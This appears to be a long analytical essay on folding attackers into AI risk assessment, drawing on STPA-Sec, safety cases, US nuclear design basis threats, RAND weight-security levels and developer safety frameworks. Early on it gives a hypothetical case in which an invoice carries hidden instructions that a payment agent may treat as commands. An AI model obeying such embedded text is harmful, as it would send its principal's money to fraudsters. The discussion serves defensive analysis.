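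Suppose a small company lets an AI agent read its email and pay its suppliers. The owner sets the rules and approves large payments, the agent sends payment orders to the bank, and the bank sends back receipts and balances. The analysts list three possible losses: the company could lose money, fail to pay a debt, or make a payment that helps to harm someone outside the company. They then examine the payment order.

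| Problem with the payment order | Example | Accidental cause | Deliberate cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent sends a harmful order | It pays the wrong account | It misreads an account number | A fraudster emails an invoice with hidden instructions |
| It fails to send a necessary order | It never pays the insurance bill | The email system files the bill as spam | An employee deletes the bill |
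| It sends the order too early | It pays before the owner approves | A software fault skips the approval step | Someone forges the owner's approval |
| It goes on sending orders too long | It keeps paying for a cancelled service | Nobody records the cancellation | The supplier's accomplice in the company hides the cancellation |

The analysts can now write a requirement, for example that the bank must not send money to a new account until the owner has confirmed the details by phoning the supplier on a number already on file. This protects the company from both a misread account number and a forged invoice, and the analysts don't need to know who the fraudster is.

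The cause of a loss can still matter when analysts choose a defence. Many bank account numbers include check digits, which catch most copying errors. These would probably stop a payment to a misread number, but not a payment to a fraudster, who would supply a real account number with valid check digits. Like Alice's checksum, they protect against accidents but not attackers. An analyst who took "prevent the loss, whatever the cause" too literally might consider check digits sufficient.

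The agent also makes the diagram less reliable. In the diagram, an invoice is information and the owner's message is a command. A language model receives both as text, so a sentence hidden in an invoice may work as a command. To find this problem, the analysts have to ask what could give the agent orders besides the people shown in charge of it.

Suppose the owner is the criminal and uses the agent to buy poison, so requiring his approval protects nobody. The analysts have a reason to consider him only because they included harm to outsiders among the losses. If they had listed only the company's own losses, they could have followed every step of STPA-Sec correctly and never considered misuse. An AI developer that adopts the method therefore still has to decide at the start whose losses count.

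STPA-Sec has other limits. Its developers acknowledge that nobody can prove that a list of causes is complete. They reported that in safety work, STPA found more ways for things to go wrong than older methods, apparently with less effort. But when they introduced STPA-Sec, they had only begun to try it on cybersecurity, and a formal comparison with teams of professional attackers was unfinished.

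The method also gives analysts no way to decide which problems to fix first. *Model-based Safety and Security Co-analysis* (Kolb, Nicoletti and colleagues, 2021) compares 14 ways of modelling safety and security together. It lists the approach behind STPA-Sec as a way to identify hazards and unwanted behaviour, while some of the others also calculate an attack's cost or likelihood. The payment company would need another way to decide whether to deal with forged invoices before forged approvals.

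### Rewriting a safety case

A company that already has a safety case can add attackers to it without starting again. *Security-Informed Safety* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud, 2013) shows how, using an outline case for a device such as an infusion pump, which delivers medicine into a patient's body. The main claim is that the pump works acceptably in use. Engineers must show that it is acceptable now and will remain so. To show that it is acceptable now, they need evidence that the pump is set up properly, that its users are trained, and that the pump the hospital bought matches the one that was tested.

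Bloomfield and colleagues examined how an attacker would affect these claims. They found that the hazards stay the same, but engineers may have to revise how likely they think a hazard is to cause an accident. Some claims keep their wording but need more evidence. For instance, training has to include security. The evidence also becomes less certain, because an attacker may have tampered with a testing tool so that it inserts malicious code or hides what it finds. The claim about the future needs more work because attackers improve as the pump ages, so the hospital may have to replace it sooner than planned.

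Bloomfield and colleagues also added new claims, including that the pump keeps secret any information that would help an attacker and that the service does not help anyone attack the pump itself "or others". They were probably thinking of an attacker using a hijacked device against other systems. But an AI developer could make the same claim about a chatbot and apply it to a paying customer who wants to poison a relative. The safety case would then need evidence about the poisoner, and a reviewer could see if there was none.

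To support the claims, the engineers choose measures from a catalogue of security controls published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. For the claim that someone has set the device up properly, Bloomfield and colleagues suggest giving each person only the access their job requires and dividing sensitive tasks between people. An AI developer could apply the same measures to employees who can switch off a filter.

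A risk assessment in eight steps accompanies the rewriting:

1. Describe the system and agree what the assessment covers.
2. Identify possible attackers and what they might do.
3. Adjust the description to the level of detail that those threats call for.
4. Make a preliminary analysis of consequences, weaknesses and existing defences.
5. Choose specific attack scenarios.
6. Match attackers to the scenarios and rank the consequences by risk.
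7. Review the defences and decide whether the system needs more.
8. Report the results to the people who need them.

In the fifth and sixth steps, the engineers limit the work by focusing on the worst consequences and on what differs from the existing system.

Bloomfield and colleagues admit that a large part of the safety case has to deal with security, that the company may have to change the product's design, and that a new security function can make a device less reliable. They also expect difficulty in showing that the security risks are as low as is reasonably practicable, a common test in safety work. Their pump example was only an outline, and they were still working on a realistic one. More than a decade later, the Safety-Critical Systems Club, a professional network, published its own framework for such arguments. Its *Security Informed Safety* (2025) explains that engineers still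 had little guidance on how to structure them.

### Stating both aims for AI

Qi and colleagues want AI developers and regulators to state explicitly that risk management aims both to prevent the harm a system may do and to protect the system from attackers. This is a more modest request than a joint method. They argue that if only one aim is written down, people are likely to neglect the other.

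Qi and colleagues use medical devices as an example. Manufacturers in the United States already had to manage safety risks under federal quality regulations. Even so, the Food and Drug Administration had to issue guidance in 2014 to make sure manufacturers considered cybersecurity, and in 2022 Congress passed legislation requiring it. Qi and colleagues conclude that these extra measures were necessary because the earlier assessments had left security out.

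This history is good evidence that rule-makers should mention attackers explicitly, but weaker evidence for a joint assessment. The regulator and Congress dealt with the problem by adding cybersecurity rules to the existing safety rules, so a supporter of separate assessments could cite the same events.

Qi and colleagues see a similar imbalance in AI companies' reports. In Meta's 2023 report on its Llama 2 model, they found the word "safety" 299 times and "security" five times, and none of the five concerned the security of AI. A word count can mislead, since a company may discuss jailbreaks under the heading of safety. But Qi and colleagues also say that such reports seldom examine the models' weaknesses against attackers systematically.

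If "safety" means only accidents, an assessment that covers both safety and security will still leave out the poisoner, because he causes harm deliberately and doesn't attack the AI system. A developer can avoid this by stating the scope at the start of its assessment, for example that it covers harm to anyone from the use of the chatbot, including by people who mean to cause harm.

### Whether a joint assessment is manageable

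One worry is that including attackers would make the safety assessment too large. Engineers can list the main ways a pump breaks down, but a safety team could never list every method of attack, because attackers keep inventing new ones.

One answer is to sort problems by their effects. *SAFE and Secure* separates how an error immediately affects a component from what caused the error. In the company with the payment agent, an order to the bank might arrive late, twice, with the wrong amount or not at all. The analysts can study each effect once, whether a software fault or an attacker caused it. A new kind of attack adds to their work only if it has an effect they haven't already considered.

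Kolb and colleagues note that if a diagram doesn't distinguish failures from attacks, engineers can keep using their existing software but can't study conflicts between safety and security. The usual example of such a conflict is a locked door, which keeps out burglars but can trap people in a fire.

Merging the diagrams also creates an arithmetic problem. Suppose a lock can fail in either of two independent ways, each with a 10% chance. In a fault tree, the diagram safety engineers use, the chance of failure is 19%, which is 10% plus 10% minus the 1% chance that both happen. Now suppose a burglar has two ways to get in, each with a 10% chance of success. In an attack tree, the security engineers' version, the chance of a break-in is 10%, because security engineers assume the burglar picks the better option. Anyone who combines the two diagrams has to decide which rule applies where.

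Kolb and colleagues examined 14 approaches and found that none had a new way to represent how safety and security affect each other, or a new measure of the trade-offs between them. They conclude that this interaction is "still ill-understood".

Safety and security can conflict in a chatbot, as they can with a locked door. A chatbot that refuses every question about poisons gives no help to a poisoner, but also none to a parent whose child has just swallowed bleach. Working alone, a security team might favour refusing, while a safety team might want the chatbot to answer. A joint assessment would at least consider both the parent and the poisoner, even though existing methods can't calculate the right balance.

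IET warns that in many organisations safety and security come together only under managers so senior that they may lack the technical knowledge to judge the combined risk. In its code, IET asks safety and security engineers to work closely together, though it does not recommend merging the two disciplines completely. It also asks the organisation to make a deliberate decision when their goals conflict. For the chatbot, someone with authority over both teams has to decide which questions about poisons it will answer, knowing that both the parent and the poisoner may ask them.

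## The case for including attackers up to a stated capability

A developer can also include attackers in its safety assessment but limit how strong an attacker it has to stop. For example, it might commit to stopping a poisoner who tries every jailbreak he can find online, but leave it to the government to stop an intelligence agency that can spend a year on the problem.

People who take this position accept that safety engineers have to deal with attackers and that no company can stop all of them. With a stated limit on the attackers' capability, engineers know when they have done enough and an inspector knows what to test. But someone has to choose the limit, and someone has to deal with attackers who exceed it. Regulators of US nuclear power plants have worked on both problems since 1967.

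### Enemies of the United States

In the 1960s US officials feared that Cuba might attack nuclear power plants in Florida, and an electricity company can't fight a foreign army. They responded with 10 CFR 50.13, which is still in force. This rule, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States* (1967), does not require reactor licence applicants to design plants to withstand attacks or sabotage by "an enemy of the United States", whether a government or another person.

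A federal court upheld the rule in 1968. *Public Citizen v. NRC* (Hall, 2009), an appeals court judgment on a later security rule, recounts the regulator's reasons for the earlier rule: designing reactors to withstand every modern weapon was impracticable, the country's armed forces and security services already had the job of stopping such attacks, and the whole nation shared the risk. Limiting an AI developer's duties would require both of the first two reasons to apply, so that the developer can't stop the attacker and someone else is working to do so. If nobody else is, excluding the attacker from the assessment doesn't make anyone safer.

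The 1967 rule excludes attackers based on who they are, which makes it hard to apply. Guards facing a truck bomb can't tell whether a foreign government paid for it. In 1994, when the regulator required barriers against vehicles, the nuclear industry argued that the rule exempted it from this requirement. The regulator disagreed, because a plant can build a vehicle barrier much more easily than it can defend against a missile. An AI developer that excludes "state attackers" will have the same difficulty, since companies often don't know who is attacking them.

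### The attacker a plant must defeat

A second rule, the design basis threat, describes attackers by what they can do. Hall dates the first version to 1977. The rule has been in section 73.1 of the regulations since 1979, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions About NRC's Design Basis Threat Final Rule*. A plant must be able to defend against such attackers with "high assurance".

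The Commission has made the attacker stronger over the years:

- In 1977 he was an individual or a group with hand-held weapons and perhaps inside information.
- In 1994 he gained a four-wheel-drive vehicle, which could carry people or a bomb. The year before, terrorists had bombed the World Trade Center with a vehicle, and an intruder had got into a nuclear plant.
- In April 2003, after the attacks of September 11, 2001, the Commission ordered plants to prepare for more attackers, more kinds of weapon and a larger vehicle bomb.
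- In 2007 a new rule gave all plants similar requirements. The attackers could now work in several teams, enter from several directions, arrive by boat and attack computers.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Design Basis Threat*, the text of the 2007 rule, also covers employees who help the attackers. It requires the plant to plan for a corrupt police officer or National Guard soldier as an outside attacker because he doesn't work for the plant, though he may be an insider in his own organisation. An AI developer would need a similar rule for the staff of the cloud company that runs its servers.

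The public can read only a general description of the attack a plant must defeat. The number of attackers and their exact weapons are in restricted documents, so a terrorist can't look up how many accomplices would be enough. The Commission can update these documents without rewriting the rule, provided the changes stay within the rule's terms.

### How the level is set

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how the Commission chose the 2003 level. Its report *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006) describes two stages in that choice.

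Threat analysts first studied intelligence on terrorist attacks around the world. They set aside capabilities that a foreign military would be more likely to use than a terrorist group. For each remaining weapon or tactic, they considered which groups had used it, how often, in what sort of country and against what sort of target. They gave less weight to weapons common in civil wars, because terrorists preparing an attack in the United States would find it harder to stay hidden.

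The analysts chose a number of attackers within the range of most known terrorist cells. They rejected a larger number because authorities would be more likely to detect a larger group. Some members of the public wanted at least 19 attackers, the number of hijackers on September 11. The Commission replied that an official report had described the attacks as four separate but coordinated hijackings. It acknowledged that the FBI had counted them as a single act by four teams, and said it had considered both views in a broader statistical analysis.

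In the second stage, the five-member Commission decided which of these threats a private guard force could reasonably be expected to defend against. It removed two weapons that the analysts thought terrorists could plausibly use against a US plant. GAO accepted that commissioners may make such judgements, but criticised them for not writing down any criteria for what was reasonable. Officials answered that detailed criteria would reduce the commissioners' discretion.

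The official attacker therefore has only the capabilities that both stages allow. If terrorists could plausibly use a weapon that private guards can't be expected to resist, the plant doesn't have to defend against it, and that defense falls to someone else or to nobody.

### What the state takes on above the level

The best-known attack above the level uses a hijacked airliner. Such an attack was clearly plausible after September 11, but the Commission left it out of the 2007 rule because stopping an airliner in flight takes military weapons, and private guards can mostly carry only weapons that civilians may own.

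The Commission named the organisations that would deal with the threat. The military watches the airspace and can send fighters. Other federal agencies screen passengers, put armed marshals on flights and control who learns to fly. In March 2006 the Commission rehearsed an aircraft attack with the Department of Homeland Security, the military and the FBI, partly to confirm what each would do.

The plants kept some responsibility. Since 2002 they have had to prepare for the fires and explosions that a crash could cause, so that they can keep the fuel cool even after losing a large part of the site. About 820 public comments asked for more, mainly shields of steel beams and cables around the reactors. The Commission refused, judging the existing measures sufficient. *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities* (Holt and Andrews, 2012) reports that in 2009 the Commission required designers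 of new reactors to show that, if a large airliner hit, either the core would still be cooled or the containment around it would stay intact.

Guards at nuclear plants also have to respond to attackers stronger than those in the official threat description. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission expects them to keep fighting, though less effectively, until help arrives. Several commenters had asked for a clear boundary between the company's duties and the government's, but the Commission called a fixed boundary "neither possible nor desirable" and preferred the two to overlap. It also acknowledged that it can't order the military to protect a plant, so the arrangement depends on cooperation.

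Opponents of the 2007 rule took it to court and lost. Hall, writing for the majority, found that the Commission had not abandoned its duty by relying on other agencies, particularly as it was coordinating with them. The third judge, Sidney Thomas, agreed that the Commission could divide the work according to what private guards can reasonably do. He dissented on aircraft because he thought the studies in the record contradicted the Commission's claim that a crash was unlikely to release dangerous radioactivity. According to one study, even a light aircraft hitting a control building could lead to a meltdown.

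The majority asked whether the Commission's decision was lawful and plausible, which is an easier test than whether it was right. Still, the Commission could point the judges to named agencies, a joint exercise and measures at the plants. Without these, its claim that others were handling the threat would have been much harder to defend.

### Whether the limit follows what operators can afford

Critics say the Commission sets the level according to what plant owners are willing to pay for. GAO's account of the 2003 revision gives them some support. The analysts sent a draft to the nuclear industry and other interested parties, and the industry's trade association objected to several items, partly because of cost. The association said that defending against one weapon would cost $1 million to $7 million per site at first and up to $2 million a year afterwards. It said that defending against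 a violent insider would require extra staff at $5 million a year per site, or $325 million a year across the country's 65 sites.

The analysts then reduced the vehicle bomb to the size the association had proposed and dropped several weapons the association had objected to. They kept one weapon that terrorists had used widely since the 1970s, but the commissioners later removed it. The analysts also kept the violent insider. The commissioners accepted this, but let plants that screened and monitored their staff treat such an insider as less likely.

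Officials said the changes came from further study of the intelligence and of what defences were reasonable, not from the industry's objections. GAO did not conclude that the officials were wrong, but it found that the process made the changes look like concessions to industry, because the same analysts were studying the intelligence and hearing the objections at the same time. Officials promised to keep the two tasks separate in future.

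Critics can compare the Commission with the Department of Energy, which sets its own official attacker for government nuclear sites. GAO found that the Department's analysts used similar intelligence, but that its list included weapons the Commission had left out, even for sites where the danger was a release of radioactivity, as at a power plant. The difference suggests that something other than intelligence lowered the Commission's level, perhaps cost or a different view of what private guards can do.

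In *Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian before House Subcommittee on National Security*, Brian, who represented the campaign group Project On Government Oversight, presented the GAO report as proof of "inappropriate influence". In the 2007 lawsuit, Public Citizen, another campaign group, argued that a limit based on what guards can "reasonably" do is unlawful because it makes public protection depend on cost. US law forbids the Commission to consider cost when it decides how much protection is adequate, and the Commission denied doing so.

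Hall found nothing in the record to support the charge. She thought the limit reflected practicality and the proper division of work between companies and government. But she added that the Commission may consider cost when it asks for more than adequate protection. It had already found protection against aircraft adequate, partly because of what other agencies were doing. Cost can therefore lawfully affect the level of protection required once the regulator has decided that others are handling the rest.

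The evidence shows that the people setting the level received cost figures, but not that they based the level on them. Outsiders can't tell whether they did, because the commissioners wrote down no criteria. There is more reason to suspect AI developers of letting cost decide when they set their own limits, since the company that chooses which attackers to consider also pays for the defences.

A regulator can lower requirements as well as raise them. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC proposes rule changes in response to EO* reports that in December 2025 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed an expiry date for its aircraft assessment rule. The Commission's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) proposed wider changes the following June, to reduce the regulatory burden while keeping security adequate. The debate over that proposal continued an argument from 2003. The Commission's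 chairman, Ho Nieh, said in a Commission press release that the proposal focused on "credible risks". The Union of Concerned Scientists, in *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026), said its clear objective was to save reactor owners money.

### Five levels for thieves of model weights

The nearest AI equivalent of the design basis threat concerns theft of a model's weights. Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024), in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report for the research institute RAND, describe five classes of attack by the people, time and money behind them:

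1. An amateur works for several days with up to $1,000.
2. One capable person works for several weeks with up to $10,000.
3. Ten experienced professionals, such as a criminal syndicate, work for several months with up to $1 million. This class also includes insiders.
4. A hundred specialists work for a year with up to $10 million and a state's resources behind them.
5. A thousand specialists, years ahead of publicly known methods, work for years with up to $1 billion. Only the most capable states could do this, and only for a top priority.

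A company reaches security level 3, for example, if it could probably stop an attack of the third class. In 2024, Nevo and colleagues judged that no company could yet reach level 5, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

Like the design basis threat, the levels depend on what attackers can do. This means a company can consider whether its defences would hold against ten professionals for several months without having to work out whether a gang is secretly employed by a government. A company can't tell from the levels which one to choose, but the developers' own frameworks and European guidance address that choice.

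### What the developers' frameworks cover

Large AI developers publish frameworks that state which dangerous capabilities they test for and which protections those capabilities require. The companies revise these frameworks often, and the 2025 versions use three different ways to limit which attackers they cover.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, version 2.2 (2025), listed the attackers that its "ASL-3" security standard was meant to stop from stealing model weights: criminal gangs, terrorists, corporate spies and most employees. The standard applied to models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make weapons of mass destruction. It excluded state operations aimed specifically at Anthropic, and a few other groups with comparable resources. It also excluded insiders working for a state and sophisticated insiders, meaning people who already had lasting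 access to the systems holding the weights or could ask for it. Anthropic adopted the wording on insiders in May 2025, shortly before it first applied the standard to a model.

Like the 1967 nuclear rule, that exclusion referred to states, and it had the same weakness. It also left out some of the people best placed to steal the weights. The nuclear regulator made the opposite choice in 2003, when it kept the violent insider among the attackers plants had to plan for, despite the industry's objections, and let plants reduce the danger by screening staff. Anthropic replaced version 2.2 with a rewritten policy, version 3.0, in February 2026, so the 2025 wording is an example of how a developer drew the line, not a guide to its current commitments.

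OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, version 2 (2025), describes the people who might misuse a model in more detail than those who might steal it. For biological and chemical weapons, the "High" threshold covers a model that could give meaningful help to a novice with basic relevant training, and the "Critical" threshold covers one that could help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat. The security requirements list types of control, such as restricted access and several layers of defence, but don't specify the most capable thief the controls must stop. An auditor could check that the controls exist, but would have to decide how strong an attack to test them against.

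Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, version 3 (2025), recommends security at about RAND level 2 for models that could help people with low to medium resources use weapons of mass destruction, and level 3 or 4 for models that could greatly speed up or automate AI research. Nuclear regulators also use a graded approach. GAO found that sites holding material for nuclear weapons must defeat a stronger attacker than power plants must, since a stolen weapon could do far more damage than sabotage. But RAND's level 2 corresponds to an attack by one capable person working for several weeks, so a criminal syndicate could be strong enough to steal a model that helps with biological weapons, even if the developer had followed the recommendation.

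The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary code for companies that have to comply with the EU's AI law. Under the Code, developers of the most advanced models set a "Security Goal" that states which attackers their security is meant to stop. These must include outsiders who don't work for a state, insiders and any other attackers the company should expect. The company must also take account of what its models can do now and are expected to do later. It can decide how capable to assume these attackers are, but it can't leave out insiders if it follows the Code.

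| Document | Misusers considered | Thieves that security must stop | Express exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, version 2.2 (replaced in 2026) | People with basic technical training who seek weapons of mass destruction | Criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and most employees | Targeted state attacks, a few groups with similar resources, sophisticated or state-controlled insiders |
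| OpenAI's framework, version 2 | Novices and, at a higher threshold, experts | No strongest thief named; the framework lists controls | None by type of thief |
| Google DeepMind's framework, version 3 | People with low to medium resources who seek weapons of mass destruction | Attackers up to about RAND level 2, 3 or 4, depending on the model | None by name; attackers above the recommended level |
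| EU Code of Practice | People who use a model for weapons of mass destruction, major cyberattacks or large-scale manipulation | Non-state outsiders, insiders and other expected attackers; the company sets their strength | None |

### Testing against the stated attacker

When an attacker's capability has a stated limit, inspectors can test defences against it. At US nuclear plants, a team playing the officially defined attacker tries to reach the vital equipment and simulate destroying it. Inspectors must hold these exercises at each plant at least once every three years. Holt and Andrews report 136 such inspections up to 2010, most with three mock attacks each. In ten of the attacks, roughly one in 40, the team "destroyed" a complete set of targets. Those plants then had to add protection.

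Those results are meaningful only because everyone knew what strength of attack the guards were supposed to defeat. The owner could have called the test unfair if the attackers had won using a weapon outside the official description, and defeating a team half the official size would not have reassured anyone.

An AI company could run a similar exercise by hiring ten professionals and giving them several months and $1 million to try to steal its weights. This would be expensive, and the testers would need legal permission and strict rules for handling the weights if they succeeded. But a failed attempt would be evidence for the company's claim to meet level 3, and a successful one would disprove it.

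Tests can also mislead when the defenders know the attack in advance. In one nuclear exercise that GAO observed, information about the planned attack may have leaked to the guards, who might then have performed better than they would against a real attacker. The same could happen in an AI developer's misuse tests. If its engineers learn beforehand which jailbreaks the testers will try, they can block those and leave similar ones working.

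AI developers publish their limits, which can help attackers just as a published safety argument can. The nuclear sector's solution, which is to publish a general description and restrict the details, would work for AI if an independent inspector could see those details. An inspector the company chooses and pays would be less convincing.

### The attackers who remain

An attacker whose capability exceeds the stated limit can still attack. In the nuclear case, several agencies had agreed to deal with such an attacker, and the plant had to limit the damage if they failed. AI developers can cite far fewer arrangements like these.

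Anthropic's 2025 policy excluded targeted state attacks but didn't name an agency that had agreed to stop them. Governments investigate hackers, warn companies and prosecute thieves. That help is valuable, but it doesn't mean a government has accepted responsibility for a particular company's weights before anyone tries to steal them. Nevo and colleagues forecast that a company will need help from national security agencies to reach level 5, but a research report doesn't oblige any agency to provide it.

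Limiting the damage is also harder for an AI developer than for a nuclear plant. Workers may still have time to cool the fuel after an aircraft strikes a reactor, but a developer can't get the copy back once a thief has copied a model's weights. So leaving attackers out of an AI developer's assessment is more serious than leaving them out of a nuclear plant's, unless another defence stops them first.

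For each type of attacker it excludes from the assessment, a developer could name the body expected to stop that attacker, state whether that body has agreed, and describe what the developer will do if that body fails. If no one has agreed, the developer might decide that a model is too dangerous to build until someone does, or accept the risk and explain why. Either way, readers could see which of the excluded attackers nobody is handling.

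The limit also needs regular review. GAO found that the nuclear regulator's analysts reviewed the threat twice a year. A limit for AI may need review at least as often, because attackers can use AI themselves. An attack that took ten professionals in 2024 may take fewer once software can do some of their work. A limit stated in people and months would then describe a more powerful attacker than it did when it was set.

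### A limit for customers

The attacker defined in nuclear security rules has to get past a fence or have help from someone inside it. Buying electricity doesn't give anyone a way to cause a meltdown, but an AI company's customers already have access to its model, and the RAND levels don't cover them. A company could reach level 5, with its weights safe from every intelligence service in the world, and its model could still give a $20-a-month subscriber a plan for poisoning people.

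The developers' frameworks and the EU Code consider misuse separately from theft. They mostly describe misusers by how much they know about weapons, which helps in judging how dangerous a model's advice would make them, but not how hard they will try to get past the safeguards. A novice in biology may be an expert in jailbreaks, or may find someone who is.

In a design basis threat for misuse, a developer might state that its safeguards must stop a person with no training in chemistry who works alone for two weeks, opens up to ten accounts and uses any jailbreak published so far. Testers could then play that person. The developer would also have to say what it does about attackers who exceed this limit, such as whether it monitors accounts for more determined users and when it calls the police.

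The number of attackers matters more for a chatbot than for a nuclear plant. A plant may never face a real attack, whereas a popular chatbot has many millions of users, some of whom will try to misuse it every day. If one user in a million is a would-be poisoner and the safeguards stop 99 of every 100, a service with 500 million users would still help five poisoners. The developer has to decide whether that is acceptable, and can't do so from the strength of a single attacker alone.

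The man who wants to poison his relative has no special skill, no team and little money. He is a weak attacker by any of these measures, so a limit based on capability would not exclude him. The frameworks leave him out because they deal with catastrophes. OpenAI's, for instance, addresses harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A developer may cover him in its ordinary usage rules and safety training. If it does, it needs to state there how much effort from a user like him the safeguards must withstand.

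## The case for placing responsibility for misuse mainly on others

Someone who uses a chatbot to help him poison a relative still has to buy the poison, give it to the relative and avoid arrest, so a shopkeeper, a doctor or a detective may have a better chance of stopping him than the AI developer. People who take this position accept that criminals use AI, but they think a developer can do little about it inside the model and that others should be responsible for most of the defence.

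*AI safety is not a model property* (2024), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in their newsletter AI Snake Oil, argues for placing responsibility for misuse mainly on parties other than the model's developer. It compares building a model that nobody can misuse to building a computer that nobody can use for bad things.

### What the model can't see

Suppose a criminal asks a model for an email telling an office worker that a project deadline is close and that she must open the attached file. An honest manager might ask for the same email. The harm is in the attachment, which the criminal adds later and the model never sees. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that a model could reliably refuse to write such phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails.

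Their longer essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, extends the argument to a whole phishing attack. The criminal searches social media for personal details, picks targets, writes to them and uses the passwords they give away. He can ask the model for help with each step in a separate, ordinary request. Only his own software connects the steps, and the model has no access to it.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that giving a model enough information to judge its users' intentions would require extensive access to people's personal data. That would break a basic rule of computer security, which is to give a program only the access it needs, and it would create a new store of data that thieves could steal.

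They would rather put the main defences where attackers use what the model produces.

| Misuse | What the model may see | Who is better placed | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | A request for an ordinary work email | Email providers, browser makers, employers | Filter messages, block malicious sites, train staff |
| Biological weapons | General questions about biology | Suppliers of synthetic DNA and dangerous materials | Screen orders, track materials |
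| Disinformation | A request to summarise a true news story | Social media platforms | Detect and label automated accounts |
| Cyberattacks | A request to find faults in some software | The software's owners | Find and fix the faults first |

This argument is strongest when the request reveals nothing about the user's intent. A man who asks how to poison a relative without a doctor noticing has made his intent clear. He becomes hard to recognise only if he thinks to pose as a toxicology student. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that training a model to refuse can hinder casual attackers, and this man may be one.

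They also make an exception for material that is harmful however it is used, such as AI-generated sexual images of children. At first they included sexual images of adults who haven't consented, but they withdrew that exception after a reader pointed out that the model has no information about whether the person consented. They added that many developers sensibly refuse all requests for nude images, because society loses much less from that than it would from a ban on emails. So even when a model can't distinguish good uses from bad, a developer still has to consider how much would be lost by refusing both.

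*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a direct reply, similarly argues that some safety measures work best in the model and others in the product or its surroundings, so a general rule that excludes either doesn't help.

### The plant owner's duty

Industrial safety offers a precedent for placing the duty on someone other than the supplier. IEC 61511 lets the company that operates a process plant bear the duty to assess its security risks. The note to clause 8.2.4, reproduced in *Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016*, explains that the owner or operating company typically has the information the assessment needs and controls the "boundary conditions", while the supplier doesn't. The maker of a pressure controller, for example, can't know whether a plant will connect it to the office network or who will hold the keys to the control room.

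A pharmacy chain that puts a chatbot in its app is in a similar position to the plant's owner. The chain decides whether the chatbot can see prescriptions or take orders, and it can pass a worrying conversation to a pharmacist. The developer of the underlying model may not know what the chatbot can access or whether a pharmacist can step in.

But the note applies only where the owner holds the information. A developer that runs its own chatbot is both supplier and operator. It holds the accounts and conversations and can suspend a customer, so by the note's reasoning the duty stays with the developer.

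Narayanan and Kapoor reach a similar conclusion. They want anyone who hosts a model to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. They consider detecting misuse afterwards far easier than building safety into the model, since an investigator can read hundreds of requests from one account and may connect them to a real attack. They acknowledged in 2024 that outsiders had little reliable evidence of how well such detection worked, because developers disclosed so little.

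The industrial comparison also fails because a chatbot's user may intend the harm. A supplier can leave precautions to a plant's owner because he doesn't want the reactor to explode. When a chatbot's user is a poisoner, the precautions have to come from people who never bought the product, such as the shop that sells the poison.

### How to work out marginal risk

If a criminal could have done the same harm without the model, keeping the model from him protects nobody. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned this thought into a method for assessing open-weight models. It measures a model's marginal risk against the danger that people already face from web searches, older software and closed models. The method has six steps, which draw on threat modelling:

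1. Identify the threat, including who might carry it out, with what resources and how.
2. Describe the existing risk, as it would be without the open model.
3. Describe the existing defences, from spam filters to criminal law.
4. Look for evidence that the model adds to the risk, given those defences.
5. Consider how easily people could defend against whatever it adds, perhaps by using AI themselves.
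6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to two kinds of misuse. In the first, a hacker uses a model to find faults in software automatically. Hackers already had automated tools for this, and so did defenders, who could run them first. The researchers knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded with open models, and they judged the marginal risk low.

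The second was the making of fake sexual images of real people. People could already make these with Photoshop or cruder AI tools, and one automated service on the messaging app Telegram had produced more than 100,000 such images of women. But users could adapt an open model to depict a particular person, and anyone could then use the adapted version without special skill. Many of these models ran on a laptop or phone, so it was no longer feasible to keep them from abusers. Platforms could remove the images and the adapted models, but not from private or encrypted channels. The researchers judged the marginal risk considerable in this case.

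The method also showed why people had been arguing past one another. Kapoor and colleagues examined seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six had left some steps incomplete. On their own, those studies couldn't show that open models had increased the danger, though they weren't necessarily wrong. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still make no systematic comparison with existing tools.

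The method's results go out of date. The low rating for finding software faults was based on the models of early 2024. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, and IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes significant advances in finding faults and writing code to exploit them. Even Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, which rejects most alarm about open models, treats the danger to computer systems as more concrete than earlier worries about biology.

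The answer also depends on what the assessor compares the chatbot with. A chatbot that answers the poisoner's follow-up questions may help him a good deal more than a library book would, but it adds nothing if a rival chatbot answers the same questions. If every developer compares its product with its rivals' products, each can truthfully report no marginal risk even though they all help him. When Anthropic launched its Mythos 5 model in June 2026, it used a broader comparison and asked whether the model could give attackers help they couldn't have got from other sources.

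Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge limits to their method. It doesn't weigh a model's benefits against its risks, so it can't settle whether to release the model. It covers only threats that somebody has already thought of. It may show that a developer and a social media platform need to cooperate, but it can't ensure that they will.

### What novices managed in a laboratory

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2024 that information was not the main obstacle for a would-be bioterrorist, who would still need materials, equipment, and the skill to keep cells alive without becoming infected. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested part of this claim in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

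Researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks in a real laboratory. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models of mid-2025, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI. Everyone worked alone on five tasks that together resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers set goals but gave no instructions, so participants had to work out which materials to use. The models ran without their safety classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests, so the filters can't explain a poor result.

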